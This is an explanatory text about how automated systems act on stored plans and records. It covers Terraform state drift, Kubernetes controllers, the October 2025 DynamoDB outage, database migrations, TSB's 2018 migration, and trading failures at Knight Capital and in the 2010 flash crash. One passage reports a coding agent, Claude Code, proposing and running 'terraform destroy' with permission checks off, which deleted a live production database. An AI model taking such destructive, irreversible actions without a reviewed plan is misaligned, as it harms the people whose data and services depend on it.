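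The opposite problem, *drift*, occurs when the real objects change and the text does not. Suppose a website is overloaded, and an engineer doubles the size of its server through AWS's control panel. Later, a colleague adds a storage folder to the configuration and runs Terraform. The refresh finds the larger server, and the plan includes shrinking it to the size in the file. If the colleague approves the plan without reading that line, the overload may return.

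The team can prevent this by putting the new size into the configuration, or by setting Terraform to ignore changes to that attribute. Terraform also has a mode that only updates the state file to match the real objects. That mode doesn't resolve the mismatch, because the configuration still specifies the smaller server.

The refresh misses some problems. HashiCorp's *Forcing Re-creation of Resources* gives the example of a program that crashes while its server keeps running. Terraform manages the server as a whole, so it typically detects nothing wrong. The refresh also takes too long in large systems, because each query takes hundreds of milliseconds and providers limit how many a customer may send. Some teams therefore turn it off and rely on the stored records.

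The refresh can also be badly wrong. If the credentials are misconfigured, Terraform may find none of the objects it manages and treat them all as deleted. HashiCorp's *terraform refresh command* warns that this older command would then remove them all from the state file without asking for confirmation. The real servers would keep running, but Terraform would then plan to build duplicates of them.

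### Kubernetes and the file as a standing order

Terraform acts only when a person or a pipeline runs it, so drift can persist for months between runs. Kubernetes, a system for running programs on a group of machines called a *cluster*, checks for drift continuously. A program called a *controller* watches the cluster, compares its observed state with the desired one, and acts on any difference. Engineers call this process *reconciliation*. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares a controller to a thermostat.

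Suppose an engineer submits a file that specifies three copies of a web server. Kubernetes stores the request and runs each copy in a container-like unit called a Pod. If a machine running one of the copies fails, the controller detects that only two remain and requests another. Other parts of Kubernetes then choose a machine and start the new copy without further action from the engineer, who may have forgotten the file by then.

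LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* explains that a controller creates a replacement even if an engineer deletes one of the Pods by hand. To run fewer copies, the engineer has to change the number in the stored request.

A command to start three copies finishes when the third one starts, but the file stays in force until someone changes or withdraws it. If a coding agent changes the 3 to 30, Kubernetes will try to maintain thirty copies long after the agent's session has ended. Some controllers also request extra machines from a cloud provider when a cluster runs short, so the edit could keep adding to the company's bill.

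Kubernetes divides this work among many small controllers so that the failure of one does not stop the others. The controllers use labels to find the objects they are responsible for, a method HashiCorp abandoned in Terraform. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a cluster may never reach a stable state, which is acceptable as long as the controllers are running and able to make useful changes.

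A Terraform configuration is also a standing order, but Terraform enforces it only when it runs. The colleague who added a storage folder on Thursday also enforced every other line in the configuration, including lines written by people who had left the company. If a pipeline runs `terraform apply` after every merge, each merge enforces the whole configuration again.

### How a restored state file led to a deleted database

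In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes losing a live website through a mix-up over state files. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses, and he had used Terraform to build its course platform on AWS. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second website to AWS. Claude advised keeping the new site separate, but he added it to the existing Terraform setup so the two could share a network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

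Grigorev was working on a new computer. He had assumed that the state file was in shared storage, but it was on his old machine. The configuration described the whole course platform and the state was empty, so when Claude ran Terraform, Terraform's plan was to create everything from scratch. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said that the plan listed about a hundred objects where he expected five or six. He had switched off the agent's permission checks, and it was already applying the plan when he noticed. Terraform had created some duplicates by the time he stopped it, but the live platform was unharmed.

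Grigorev told Claude to use AWS's command-line tool to identify the new objects and delete only those. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the state file, and copied the archive to the new one. He told Claude about the archive so that it could compare the two sets of objects. Claude unpacked it, and Grigorev didn't notice that the old state file had replaced the current one.

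Claude then had trouble deleting some of the duplicates and proposed running `terraform destroy` instead. Its reason was that Terraform had created these objects, so removing them through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead.

The command `terraform destroy` makes a plan to destroy everything Terraform manages, without naming any objects. Terraform finds them through the state file. The command would have been a reasonable way to clean up the duplicates while the state file listed them, but after Claude unpacked the archive, the file listed the live platform. At about 11 p.m. Terraform deleted the platform's network, servers, load balancers and database.

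Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The missing state file started the trouble, but by itself it led only to duplicate resources. Terraform could delete the live platform only after the correct file was back, when both Grigorev and the agent were treating everything in the state as unwanted. The agent's command was two ordinary words, which would not have shown a reviewer what it would delete. A plan would have listed the production database among the objects to destroy, but the agent ran the command with automatic approval.

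AWS had automatically backed up the database every night at 2 a.m., but it deleted these backups, called snapshots, along with the database. Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10 percent to his bill. Support staff found a snapshot that he had not known about and could not see from his own account. He had no other copy of the data. They restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion, and he rebuilt the database from it. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

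Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run `plan`, `apply` and `destroy`, which removed the last check. He now reads each plan and runs all Terraform commands himself. He also moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and set up backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup into a new database and runs a query on it, the kind of test GitLab lacked in 2017.

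In the interview, he argued that blocking specific commands is a weak defence, because a capable agent can find another way to do the same thing. In his view, an agent on a serious project should have no access to production. He gave the new site its own Terraform setup but kept both sites in one AWS account, a risk he accepts because he works alone.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Grigorev could have stopped the deletion by reading a plan. At AWS, one program writes plans and others carry them out many times a day without anyone reading them. On the night of 19 October 2025, this process failed and made DynamoDB, a database service that much of AWS relies on, unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains the cause.

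Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name such as `dynamodb.us-east-1.amazonaws.com` into the numerical addresses of machines. That name leads to many load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. AWS continually updates the DNS records as it adds machines or removes broken ones, using two kinds of program. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and writes plans specifying which ones should receive traffic and in what proportions. Three DNS Enactors, in separate groups of data centres, put the plans into effect. They work independently so that the failure of one does not stop the updates.

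An Enactor takes the latest plan, checks once that it is newer than the previously applied plan, and then works through a list of *endpoints*, the names programs use to reach the service. AWS did not publish the plan numbers, so the ones here are illustrative.

1. The first Enactor picks up plan 10, checks that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts applying it. It meets unusually long delays and has to retry several endpoints.
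2. The DNS Planner keeps working and produces many newer plans, up to plan 50.
3. The second Enactor picks up plan 50 and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
4. The second Enactor then starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At about the same time, the first Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and replaces plan 50 with plan 10. It had checked the plan's age at the start, and by now the result was out of date.
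6. The clean-up deletes plan 10 because it is so old. But plan 10 is now in force, so deleting it removes every address for the endpoint.

Programmers call this a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when independent processes happen to act in a particular order. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs looking up DynamoDB began to find an empty entry. The system could not repair itself because deleting the active plan had left its records in a state that prevented any Enactor from applying a new one. Engineers identified the problem at 12:38 a.m. and had manually restored the DNS information by 2:25 a.m.

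Nothing in AWS's account suggests that the DNS Planner wrote a bad plan. Plan 10 was presumably suitable when the Planner wrote it, and plan 50 was suitable later. The clean-up rule was reasonable as long as no old plan was in use. Having a person approve each plan as a document would not have prevented the outage, because the fault lay in when the Enactors applied and deleted the plans.

The outage is therefore evidence against treating a plan as harmless until someone acts on it, at least where programs act on every plan automatically. The DNS Planner could not change the directory itself, but its plans determined which machines customers reached. The outage is weaker evidence against separating planning from acting. AWS separated them to keep the service available, and three copies of a program that did both could have overwritten one another's work in the same way. But the separation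 did allow a delay between writing a plan and applying it, and the Enactors did not check again after the delay.

Two changes to the procedure would have interrupted this sequence. An Enactor could compare the plans' ages each time it updates an endpoint, and skip the update if its own plan is older. The clean-up could check whether a plan is in use before deleting it. Terraform addresses a related danger by letting teams lock a shared state file, so that only one person can run Terraform at a time and each run starts from the latest records.

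Restoring DynamoDB did not end the disruption. AWS's system for managing its physical servers had to renew contact with every server that had lost it. There were so many servers that some renewals expired before the system could finish, which created more work. Engineers had to limit incoming requests and restart parts of the system, and customers could not reliably start new servers until 1:50 p.m. The outage had wide public effects, and heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

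Another automatic loop then made matters worse. AWS regularly checks the machines behind its network load balancers and removes unhealthy ones from the directory. That morning, new servers were going into service before their network settings had reached them. Some checks failed although the machines were healthy, so the loop removed working machines and put them back when the next check succeeded. At 9:36 a.m. engineers brought the healthy machines back into service by turning off the part of this automation that shifts traffic away from whole groups of data centres.

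AWS disabled the DNS Planner and the DNS Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race and add protection against applying incorrect plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger such a shift. That limit should reduce the damage from a run of false readings, even if nobody has foreseen their cause.

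## Database migrations

After the October 2025 outage, AWS's engineers could restore DynamoDB's missing addresses because the machines behind them still existed. But a database often holds the only copy of a fact, such as a customer's phone number, and if a script deletes it, there may be nothing to rebuild it from.

A *database migration* is a script that engineers run once against a live database to change its *schema*, which is the arrangement of its tables and columns, or the data it holds. Many migrations are not idempotent, meaning that running them twice has a different effect from running them once. For example, a migration that converts prices from pounds to pence by multiplying them by 100 would turn £5 into 50,000 pence if it ran twice. Migration tools therefore record which scripts have run and skip those. "Migration" can also mean moving data from one system to another, as the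 British bank TSB did in 2018.

### Changes that a script can and cannot reverse

Suppose a migration contains this line:

`ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;`

If the engineer regrets it, she can restore the earlier text of her code exactly from the repository. Many tools also let her write a reverse migration for the database:

`ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN phone text;`

After she runs it, the schema is the same as before, and programs that need a phone column work again. But every phone number is blank, because neither script contains the numbers.

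A migration is a function that turns one state of the database into another, and it is reversible only if no two starting states lead to the same result. Dropping a phone number column is irreversible because two databases that differ only in their phone numbers become identical, so a script can't restore the original from the result alone. Renaming a column and multiplying every price by 100 are both reversible, but rounding prices to the nearest pound is not, because £4.60 and £5.20 both become £5.

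PlanetScale, a database hosting company, rates adding a column as generally low-risk and changing or removing one as riskier. Even an added column becomes harder to remove with time. An engineer can drop it without loss on the first day, while it is empty, but a month later it may hold thousands of customer entries.

### Splitting a name column while the application runs

Suppose a shop keeps each customer's full name in a column called `name` and wants to replace it with `first_name` and `last_name`. It could shut its website, change the table, install new code and reopen, which Hodgson (2023) calls stopping the world. If the website stays open, old and new code run side by side during the release. *Zero-Downtime Schema Migrations*, an online engineering guide, gives the example of renaming a column from `email` to `user_email`. The old code fails after the rename and the new code fails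 before it, so there is no safe time to rename the column while both are running.

The usual solution is the *expand and contract* method, in which engineers add the new columns beside the old one, switch the application to them, and then remove the old column. To split a name, the shop drops any title, then makes the last word the last name and everything before it the first name, so "Dr Ana Silva" becomes "Ana" and "Silva".

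1. **Expand.** A migration adds the two new columns, which the existing code ignores. The team then releases version 2 of the application. It still reads `name`, but whenever it saves a customer's name it also writes the two parts into the new columns.
2. **Backfill.** Once every server runs version 2, a script goes through the existing customers, 1,000 at a time, and fills in the new columns from `name`. If one server still ran version 1, a customer could change her surname there after the script had passed her row, and the new columns would keep the old surname. The backfill is idempotent, so the team can stop it and start again.
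3. **Switch.** Version 3 reads the new columns and lets customers edit each part. It also keeps `name` up to date by joining the parts, so the team can reinstall version 2 if something goes wrong.
4. **Contract.** Version 4 stops using `name`. When no server runs an earlier version, a final migration drops the column.

| Step | Way back |
|---|---|
| Expand | Reinstall version 1 and drop the new columns |
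| Backfill | Empty the new columns |
| Switch | Reinstall version 2 |
| Contract: stop using `name` | Reinstall version 3 and fill in `name` for customers saved in the meantime |
| Contract: drop `name` | **None from the live database** |

Some mistakes can still be corrected after the old column is dropped. The rule splits "Anna van der Berg" into "Anna van der" and "Berg", but joining the two parts restores her full name, and a better script could then split it properly. Lost titles can't be recovered, because "Ana" and "Silva" could have come from either "Dr Ana Silva" or "Ana Silva". A few titles are lost before the drop, because a customer who edits her name in version 3 overwrites the old entry.

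Prisma's *Expand-and-contract migrations* advises removing the old column once nothing reads it. That can be hard to establish, because a quarterly report script may still use `name` and not fail until almost three months after the column is dropped. GitLab's guide *Compatibility with multiple versions of the application running at the same time* requires separate releases for adding the new form, moving to it and removing the old one. The removal can wait until the next major release.

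### Locks

According to Tianzhou's *Zero-Downtime Database Schema Migration Strategies* (2026), a live schema change can go wrong in two ways. It can break code that is still running, which the expand-and-contract pattern prevents, or it can block the application's queries.

Queries get blocked because databases use *locks*, which keep other programs from using a table or row while one program changes it. Programs that only read a table can share it. In PostgreSQL, the database GitLab uses, many changes to a table's structure require exclusive access to the table, so every other query on it has to wait.

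Adding an empty column alters only the table's description and takes milliseconds, whatever the table's size. Other changes, such as switching a column to a larger number type, make the database rewrite every row. If it rewrites 100,000 rows a second, the change takes a hundredth of a second on a test copy with 1,000 rows and an hour on a live table with 360 million.

Even a change that takes milliseconds can halt a busy table. Suppose a long report on the shop's customers has 20 minutes left to run. The migration that adds the two name columns can't start until the report finishes, and PostgreSQL makes later queries on the table wait behind the migration, even though they could have run alongside the report. At 200 queries a second, 12,000 would be waiting after one minute, but the website would run out of database connections well before then. The test copy would not reveal the problem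 unless a report happened to be running on it too.

Engineers can set a time limit so that the migration stops after waiting two seconds and retries later. The shop's backfill runs in batches for a similar reason, since each batch locks only 1,000 rows, and only briefly.

### What a backup restores

A working backup may still hold the dropped `name` column, but jbreland's and GitLab's backups did not work. Many databases also log every change, so a team with a full backup and the log since then can rebuild the database as it stood at any moment the log covers. Engineers call this *point-in-time recovery*. But companies delete old backups. If the shop keeps its backups for 30 days and discovers in the third month that it needed the titles, it will have no copy left.

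Suppose a faulty migration marks 3,000 paid invoices as unpaid at 14:00, and the company notices at 16:30. It can restore the database to its state at 13:59, which corrects the invoices but loses the 800 orders customers placed after the migration. To keep those orders, the company can instead restore the backup to a second database and copy only the invoice statuses across. It then has to work out which invoices really changed status during those two and a half hours and avoid overwriting their statuses.

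Neither method changes anything outside the database. If a scheduled job emailed payment reminders at 15:00, 3,000 customers have received them, and some may have paid again. Staff may have suspended other customers' accounts because of the false debts, and those customers may have bought what they needed elsewhere. The company can apologise and send refunds, but it first has to find out who paid twice. If it restored the whole database, its records of the second payments are gone, and it will have to get them from the bank.

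### TSB's migration in April 2018

Lloyds Banking Group made TSB a separate bank in 2014 but continued to run TSB's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB the following year and planned to move it to a new version of Sabadell's platform. Sabadell's subsidiary SABIS built the platform, relying on 85 other suppliers.

TSB moved most of its operations over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. Its chief executive, Paul Pester, told British MPs at a Treasury Committee hearing that the move involved 5.2 million customers, 1.3 billion records and £31 billion in balances (*Oral evidence*, 2018).

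Two regulators investigated what followed. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees whether banks are sound. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB chose one large move over a series of smaller ones partly because of the cost and difficulty of running the bank across two providers' platforms. It had moved some services earlier, including cash machines. But once it had moved the customer data, the old platform would be out of use within a very short time, and going back was "essentially impossible". By contrast, the shop in the name example could keep its old column for months after the switch.

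According to IBM, quoted in Computer Weekly, the team on a similar project at another financial organisation ran several trial migrations, reversed them and fixed the problems before launch. It then opened the new system to team members, staff and selected groups of customers before everyone else. TSB also ran a pilot, with more than 1,600 employees (TSB, 2019).

TSB tested the data transfer separately from the service that would use the data. It rehearsed the transfer repeatedly, including within the time available on the migration weekend. For the service, it checked first whether functions such as payments worked, then whether the platform could handle many customers at once. Work on the functions ran more than a year late, and TSB finished testing them only by postponing some until after the move. It also dropped a planned phase of repeating earlier tests on the changed code.

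The platform ran in two data centres, which were meant to share the load. TSB planned to test both together under heavy use, but this would have put cash machines out of action for three to four hours. SABIS proposed testing only one, and TSB accepted, on the mistaken assumption that the two were configured identically. After the launch, a customer could log in at one data centre and have her next request go to the other, which had no record of her session and returned an error. The FCA considers it likely that a test on both would have found the problem. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) more cautiously calls the omission a lost opportunity to find some of the errors.

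Internet banking and the mobile app opened on the Sunday evening, but TSB shut them again at 7 p.m. because about 40 customers had reported seeing other people's finances, typically those of relatives. On Monday, about 10 percent of login attempts succeeded on internet banking and between 65 and 80 percent on the app. That day, 59 percent of the payments attempted on internet banking failed, as did 48 percent of those attempted on the app. Customers who phoned waited about 90 minutes, and faults affected all 550 branches. Up to 1.9 million customers could not reach their accounts online, according to the consumer organisation Which? (2018). TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. By the following April, it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress.

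Nevertheless, the data had moved correctly. Pester told the Treasury Committee that the balances matched "to the penny", and both regulators call the data migration successful. On the Monday that most internet banking logins failed, Sabadell announced that it had "successfully completed the TSB technology migration". Its chief operating officer, Miguel Montes, later told MPs that the bank had relied on evidence about the data and the initial opening of the services.

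Checking that each balance is the same on the old and new platforms is much like checking one of Lehman's S-programs, because the right answer is fixed in advance. But this check does not cover what customers will see. The FCA lists customers who saw wrong past balances or missing transactions, and others who could not find their mortgage accounts. Some paid twice because an error message appeared after a payment had gone through. Another problem let 440 customers see online the accounts of someone they were linked to, for example through a power of attorney. Such links had previously given access only in branches, so the new platform may well have used correct records wrongly.

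Pester told the committee that the migration was not a complete failure, since the bank's "underlying engine" was still processing standing orders, direct debits and card payments. The PRA agrees that the underlying payment systems worked, and wrong balances for millions of people would have been much harder to put right. But correct records were of little benefit to customers who couldn't reach their money.

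An independent review that TSB commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May concluded that the platform had not been ready for all of TSB's customers, Computer Weekly reports. Pester responded, in the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*, that if the findings were right, SABIS had kept the decision to test only one data centre from him and the board. The PRA found that nobody had referred the decision to senior managers because the IT staff regarded it as purely technical, though the final test report did mention it the day before the board met. TSB's board disputed parts of the review and stressed that the data centres had been configured inconsistently. The two explanations are compatible, because the inconsistent configuration caused many of the failures and nobody discovered it without the missing test.

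The FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, then TSB's chief information officer, £81,620. The regulators penalised the bank for how it planned the programme, managed its risks and supervised SABIS, but found no fault with the data transfer.

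## Automated trading programs

TSB's staff could at least show that the records they had moved were correct, but a trading program has no such partial success. A firm writes one to make money by buying and selling shares, futures or currencies, and nobody there values the code for itself. Two firms could run identical programs on the same morning, and one could profit while the other lost money because its orders reached the exchange a moment later.

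### From market data to a risk limit

Consider a program that buys 1,000 shares in a company when the price drops 0.5 percent below its average for the last ten minutes, on the theory that the price will recover. It repeats these steps, perhaps thousands of times a day:

1. It receives *market data* from the exchange, mainly the latest trades and the *order book*, which lists the offers to buy and sell at each price.
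2. It calculates a *signal*, here the gap between the price and its recent average.
3. If the gap is large enough, it sends an *order* for 1,000 shares.
4. The exchange matches the order with sellers. This is the *execution*, and it may be partial, with 600 shares now and the other 400 later or never.
5. The program updates its *position*, the record of what the firm holds.
6. Before it sends another order, it compares the position with a *risk limit*, such as a maximum of 20,000 shares.

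In the control loop, the data feed is the sensor, the signal and the limit are part of the controller, and the connection to the exchange, backed by the firm's money, is the actuator. A mistake at one step carries over to the next. For example, if the program loses count of its executions, it will keep buying shares it already has.

### What a backtest leaves out

Before risking money, a firm usually runs a *backtest*, which applies the strategy to recorded market data and calculates what it would have earned. A firm can use a backtest to rule out a bad strategy at little expense, but not to determine how well a good one will perform, because the recorded prices don't reflect how the strategy's own trades would have affected the market.

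Real orders use up the offers in the order book. If sellers are offering 500 shares at £10.00, 500 at £10.01 and 1,000 at £10.03, a firm that buys 2,000 at once pays £10.0175 on average, and the lowest remaining offer is above £10.03. Sellers may also raise their prices when they notice steady buying, and rival programs may buy first to resell. Firms therefore split a large order into many small ones. According to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), they spread these over anything from several minutes to several days.

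*On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) divides each price change into the change that would have happened if the investor had not traded, called the "market-without-me", and the investor's own *price impact*. A simple backtest sets the impact to zero. In live trading, the investor sees only the sum of the two parts and has to average over many orders to estimate how much of the movement its own trades caused.

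### The square-root rule

The usual estimate of price impact is

impact ≈ *Y* × σ × √(*Q*/*V*)

*Q* is the total size of the order across all its pieces, and *V* is the number of shares the market trades in a day. Daily volatility, σ, is the typical size of a day's price change, and *Y* is a number around 1 that researchers estimate from data.

Suppose *Y* is 1 and the share's daily volatility is 2 percent. An order for 1 percent of daily volume moves the price by 2 percent × √0.01, or 0.2 percent. An order for 25 percent of daily volume moves it by 2 percent × √0.25, or 1 percent. The second order is 25 times as large but moves the price only five times as much.

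Impact can still turn a profitable strategy into a losing one. Bouchaud and colleagues note that the price also follows a square-root curve while the firm works through its order, so the firm pays an average of two-thirds of the final impact on each share. If a backtest without impact shows a gain of 0.5 percent per trade, the strategy gains about 0.37 percent when the order is 1 percent of daily volume and loses about 0.17 percent when it is 25 percent, before the cost of selling the shares again. On these assumptions, total profit is highest when each order is about 6 percent of daily volume and disappears at about 14 percent, whereas the backtest would have shown profit rising up to the largest order the firm could afford.

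The best evidence for the square root comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which studied every trading account for all the frequently traded stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. The study covered 2,299 cases, counting a stock twice if it traded both before and after an upgrade of the exchange's system. The average exponent was 0.489, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root. The same method also gave 0.489 in a simulated market that obeyed the square root exactly, so the small shortfall probably comes from the method. One weakness is that the study treated consecutive orders in the same direction from one account as a single large order, which may not match what the trader intended.

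Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the rule on Apple shares over 178 trading days. The data did not identify the traders, so Vasaikar had to reconstruct large orders from anonymous records. The square root fitted better than a straight line or a logarithm. But Vasaikar fixed the exponent at one half instead of measuring it, and the estimate of *Y* fell by half after a correction for bias. With a daily volatility of 2 percent, the published values of *Y* give these impacts:

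| Value of *Y* | Order for 1% of daily volume | Order for 25% of daily volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (round figure) | 0.20% | 1.00% |
| 0.84 (Sato and Kanazawa, average) | 0.17% | 0.84% |
| 0.69 (Vasaikar, uncorrected) | 0.14% | 0.69% |
| 0.34 (Vasaikar, corrected) | 0.07% | 0.34% |

Besides the size of *Y*, researchers disagree about whether the exponent should vary from stock to stock. Sato and Kanazawa tested two theories that derive a stock's exponent from how the sizes of its large orders vary, and found no correlation between the exponent and that variation. This is strong evidence against both theories, but only for Tokyo.

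The rule also has a limited range. *Co-impact* (2018) found that it holds relatively well for orders between about 0.1 and 10 percent of volume, so the figures for 25 percent are an extrapolation. Very small orders seem to move the price more than the rule predicts, because large investors often trade in the same direction at the same time and their other orders cause most of the movement attributed to the small one.

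The least settled question is why the rule holds. Under the rule, an order has the same impact whether the firm trades at 0.1 percent of the market's pace or at 1 percent. Bouchaud and colleagues point out that a large family of simple models predicts about 3.2 times as much impact for the faster order, a difference too big for researchers to have missed. Bonart recently proposed that the rule follows from the fact that price changes are nearly unpredictable. On this account, each trade adds a similar amount to the variance of the price, so the typical deviation grows with the square root of the number of trades. Bouchaud and colleagues object that the typical deviation can grow without any average push in one direction, as in a random walk. They also doubt that trades by the same investor could be identified in an anonymous market, as the proposal requires.

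How well a backtest predicts trading results depends partly on why prices rise after a large purchase. If the buyer was acting on information, prices might have risen anyway, and the recorded prices are a fair guide. If the purchase itself pushed prices up, the backtest left out that cost. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) supports the second explanation. It used Tokyo data to build artificial large orders out of trades by unrelated investors, and these had the same impact as real ones, although they did not reflect any single investor's knowledge.

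### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest US stockbrokers, lost over $460 million because a trading program failed to count the trades it had executed. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports the findings of an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading.

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new scheme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written new code for its order router. The router takes a customer's order, the "parent" order, and sends smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it has filled the parent. The new code responded to a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order. Knight had used the same flag to activate a function called Power Peg, which it stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted executed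 shares, which Power Peg needed in order to stop, and did not test Power Peg again.

Knight released the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked his work. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working count. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but did not send this information to the router.

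In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million executions. Knight traded over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those stocks, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74 that it would have to buy back. Knight lost roughly $10 million for every minute the program ran.

In one attempt to fix the problem while the router was still trading, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders with the flag were still arriving, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well. The rollback, normally the safe response to a bad release, made the problem worse because the old code was the dangerous part.

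Knight could have noticed the problem earlier. From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The company had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Its main monitoring screen depended on people watching it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

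In 37 stocks, Knight's executions made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 percent. The SEC notes that some other investors got worse prices than they would have without Knight's trades, and some got better ones.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Knight's router malfunctioned, but a program can also contribute to a crash while doing exactly what its user chose. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. That September, staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's main findings.

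A mutual fund company, which journalists later identified as Waddell & Reed, decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the trader could have sold the contracts as a block, given them to a broker to manage or handled the sale personally, but used an automated program. The program's rule was to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

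If the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, this rule sells 900 a minute and takes 83 minutes to sell 75,000. If volume rises to 80,000 a minute, it sells 7,200 a minute and finishes in under 11 minutes. During the crash, volume was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, and the real order took about 20 minutes. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) compares it with two orders of similar size in previous months, which took five and six hours.

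The rule treats high volume as a sign that the market can absorb more selling, but the program did not track price or how many buyers were left. On 6 May, high volume was misleading because high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and hold positions only briefly, were passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the finding that they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49 percent of the total, while buying a net total of only about 200. CNNMoney (2010) explains that the selling program responded to the rise in volume by sending more orders. By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

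The E-mini fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. The exchange's own software then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the pause, and it sold most or all of the rest as prices rose. Some individual shares swung far more widely. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, report that shares of the consulting firm Accenture went from about $40 to one cent and back within minutes.

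The regulators' staff blamed the large order, a nervous market and the reactions of other programs. Kirilenko and colleagues broadly agree. They conclude that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price ahead of slower traders. The official report drew on preliminary results from their study, so the two are not independent.

Many people doubted that one order could have caused such a large fall. The order was about 3.3 percent of normal daily trading in the E-mini, and daily volatility was 1.07 percent. With *Y* at 1, the square-root rule gives an impact of about 0.2 percent, roughly a twenty-sixth of the actual fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva use a different formula, which predicts larger effects in very active markets but still gives only 0.61 percent. They suggest that selling about fifteen times faster than usual caused the rest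 of the fall, though they accept that this is speculative. The average impact of normal orders is clearly a poor guide to what happens on a day when buyers withdraw.

In 2015 the US government alleged another cause when it accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of *spoofing*, or placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them. Many false offers to sell can make other traders expect prices to fall. The CFTC claimed that his activity "directly contributed" to the crash, as quoted in the magazine Nautilus. Aldrich and colleagues examined the whole E-mini order book, millisecond by millisecond, and consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. His orders were far from the current price, and the researchers found little or no relationship between such orders and later prices. They found the staff's original explanation consistent with the data.

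Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, put more weight on the links between markets. Some traders normally buy a share or index wherever it is cheap and sell it wherever it is expensive, so a falling market attracts buyers from other markets. According to INSEAD Knowledge, Menkveld and Yueshen found that prices stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were the first to crash. They call this evidence suggestive. It also fits the staff's account, because an order can do more damage once buyers stop coming from other markets.

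Nobody can rerun the day without the selling program or without Sarao. Aldrich and colleagues add that researchers don't have the code of the other trading programs active that day, so they can't rule out that one of them was watching orders far from the market price and withdrew because of Sarao's. Even if one did, they argue, neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen the crash.

### Judging conduct as well as code

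Regulators oversee automated trading partly through brokers' controls on orders, rather than by approving programs line by line. The SEC's market access rule, adopted six months after the flash crash, requires brokers that can send orders to US exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that are erroneous, duplicated or beyond preset financial limits. Brokers must review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them.

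Knight was the first company the SEC penalised under this rule. It settled for $12 million (SEC, 2013) without admitting or denying the findings. The case against Knight was that it had no second check on the installation, no automatic limit at the point where orders left the router, and no instructions for disconnecting a faulty system. The fault in its code was not itself the basis of the case, since all large programs have faults. Knight's reviewers had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not asked what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

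Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and sent prices based on it to the live market, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem without considering whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

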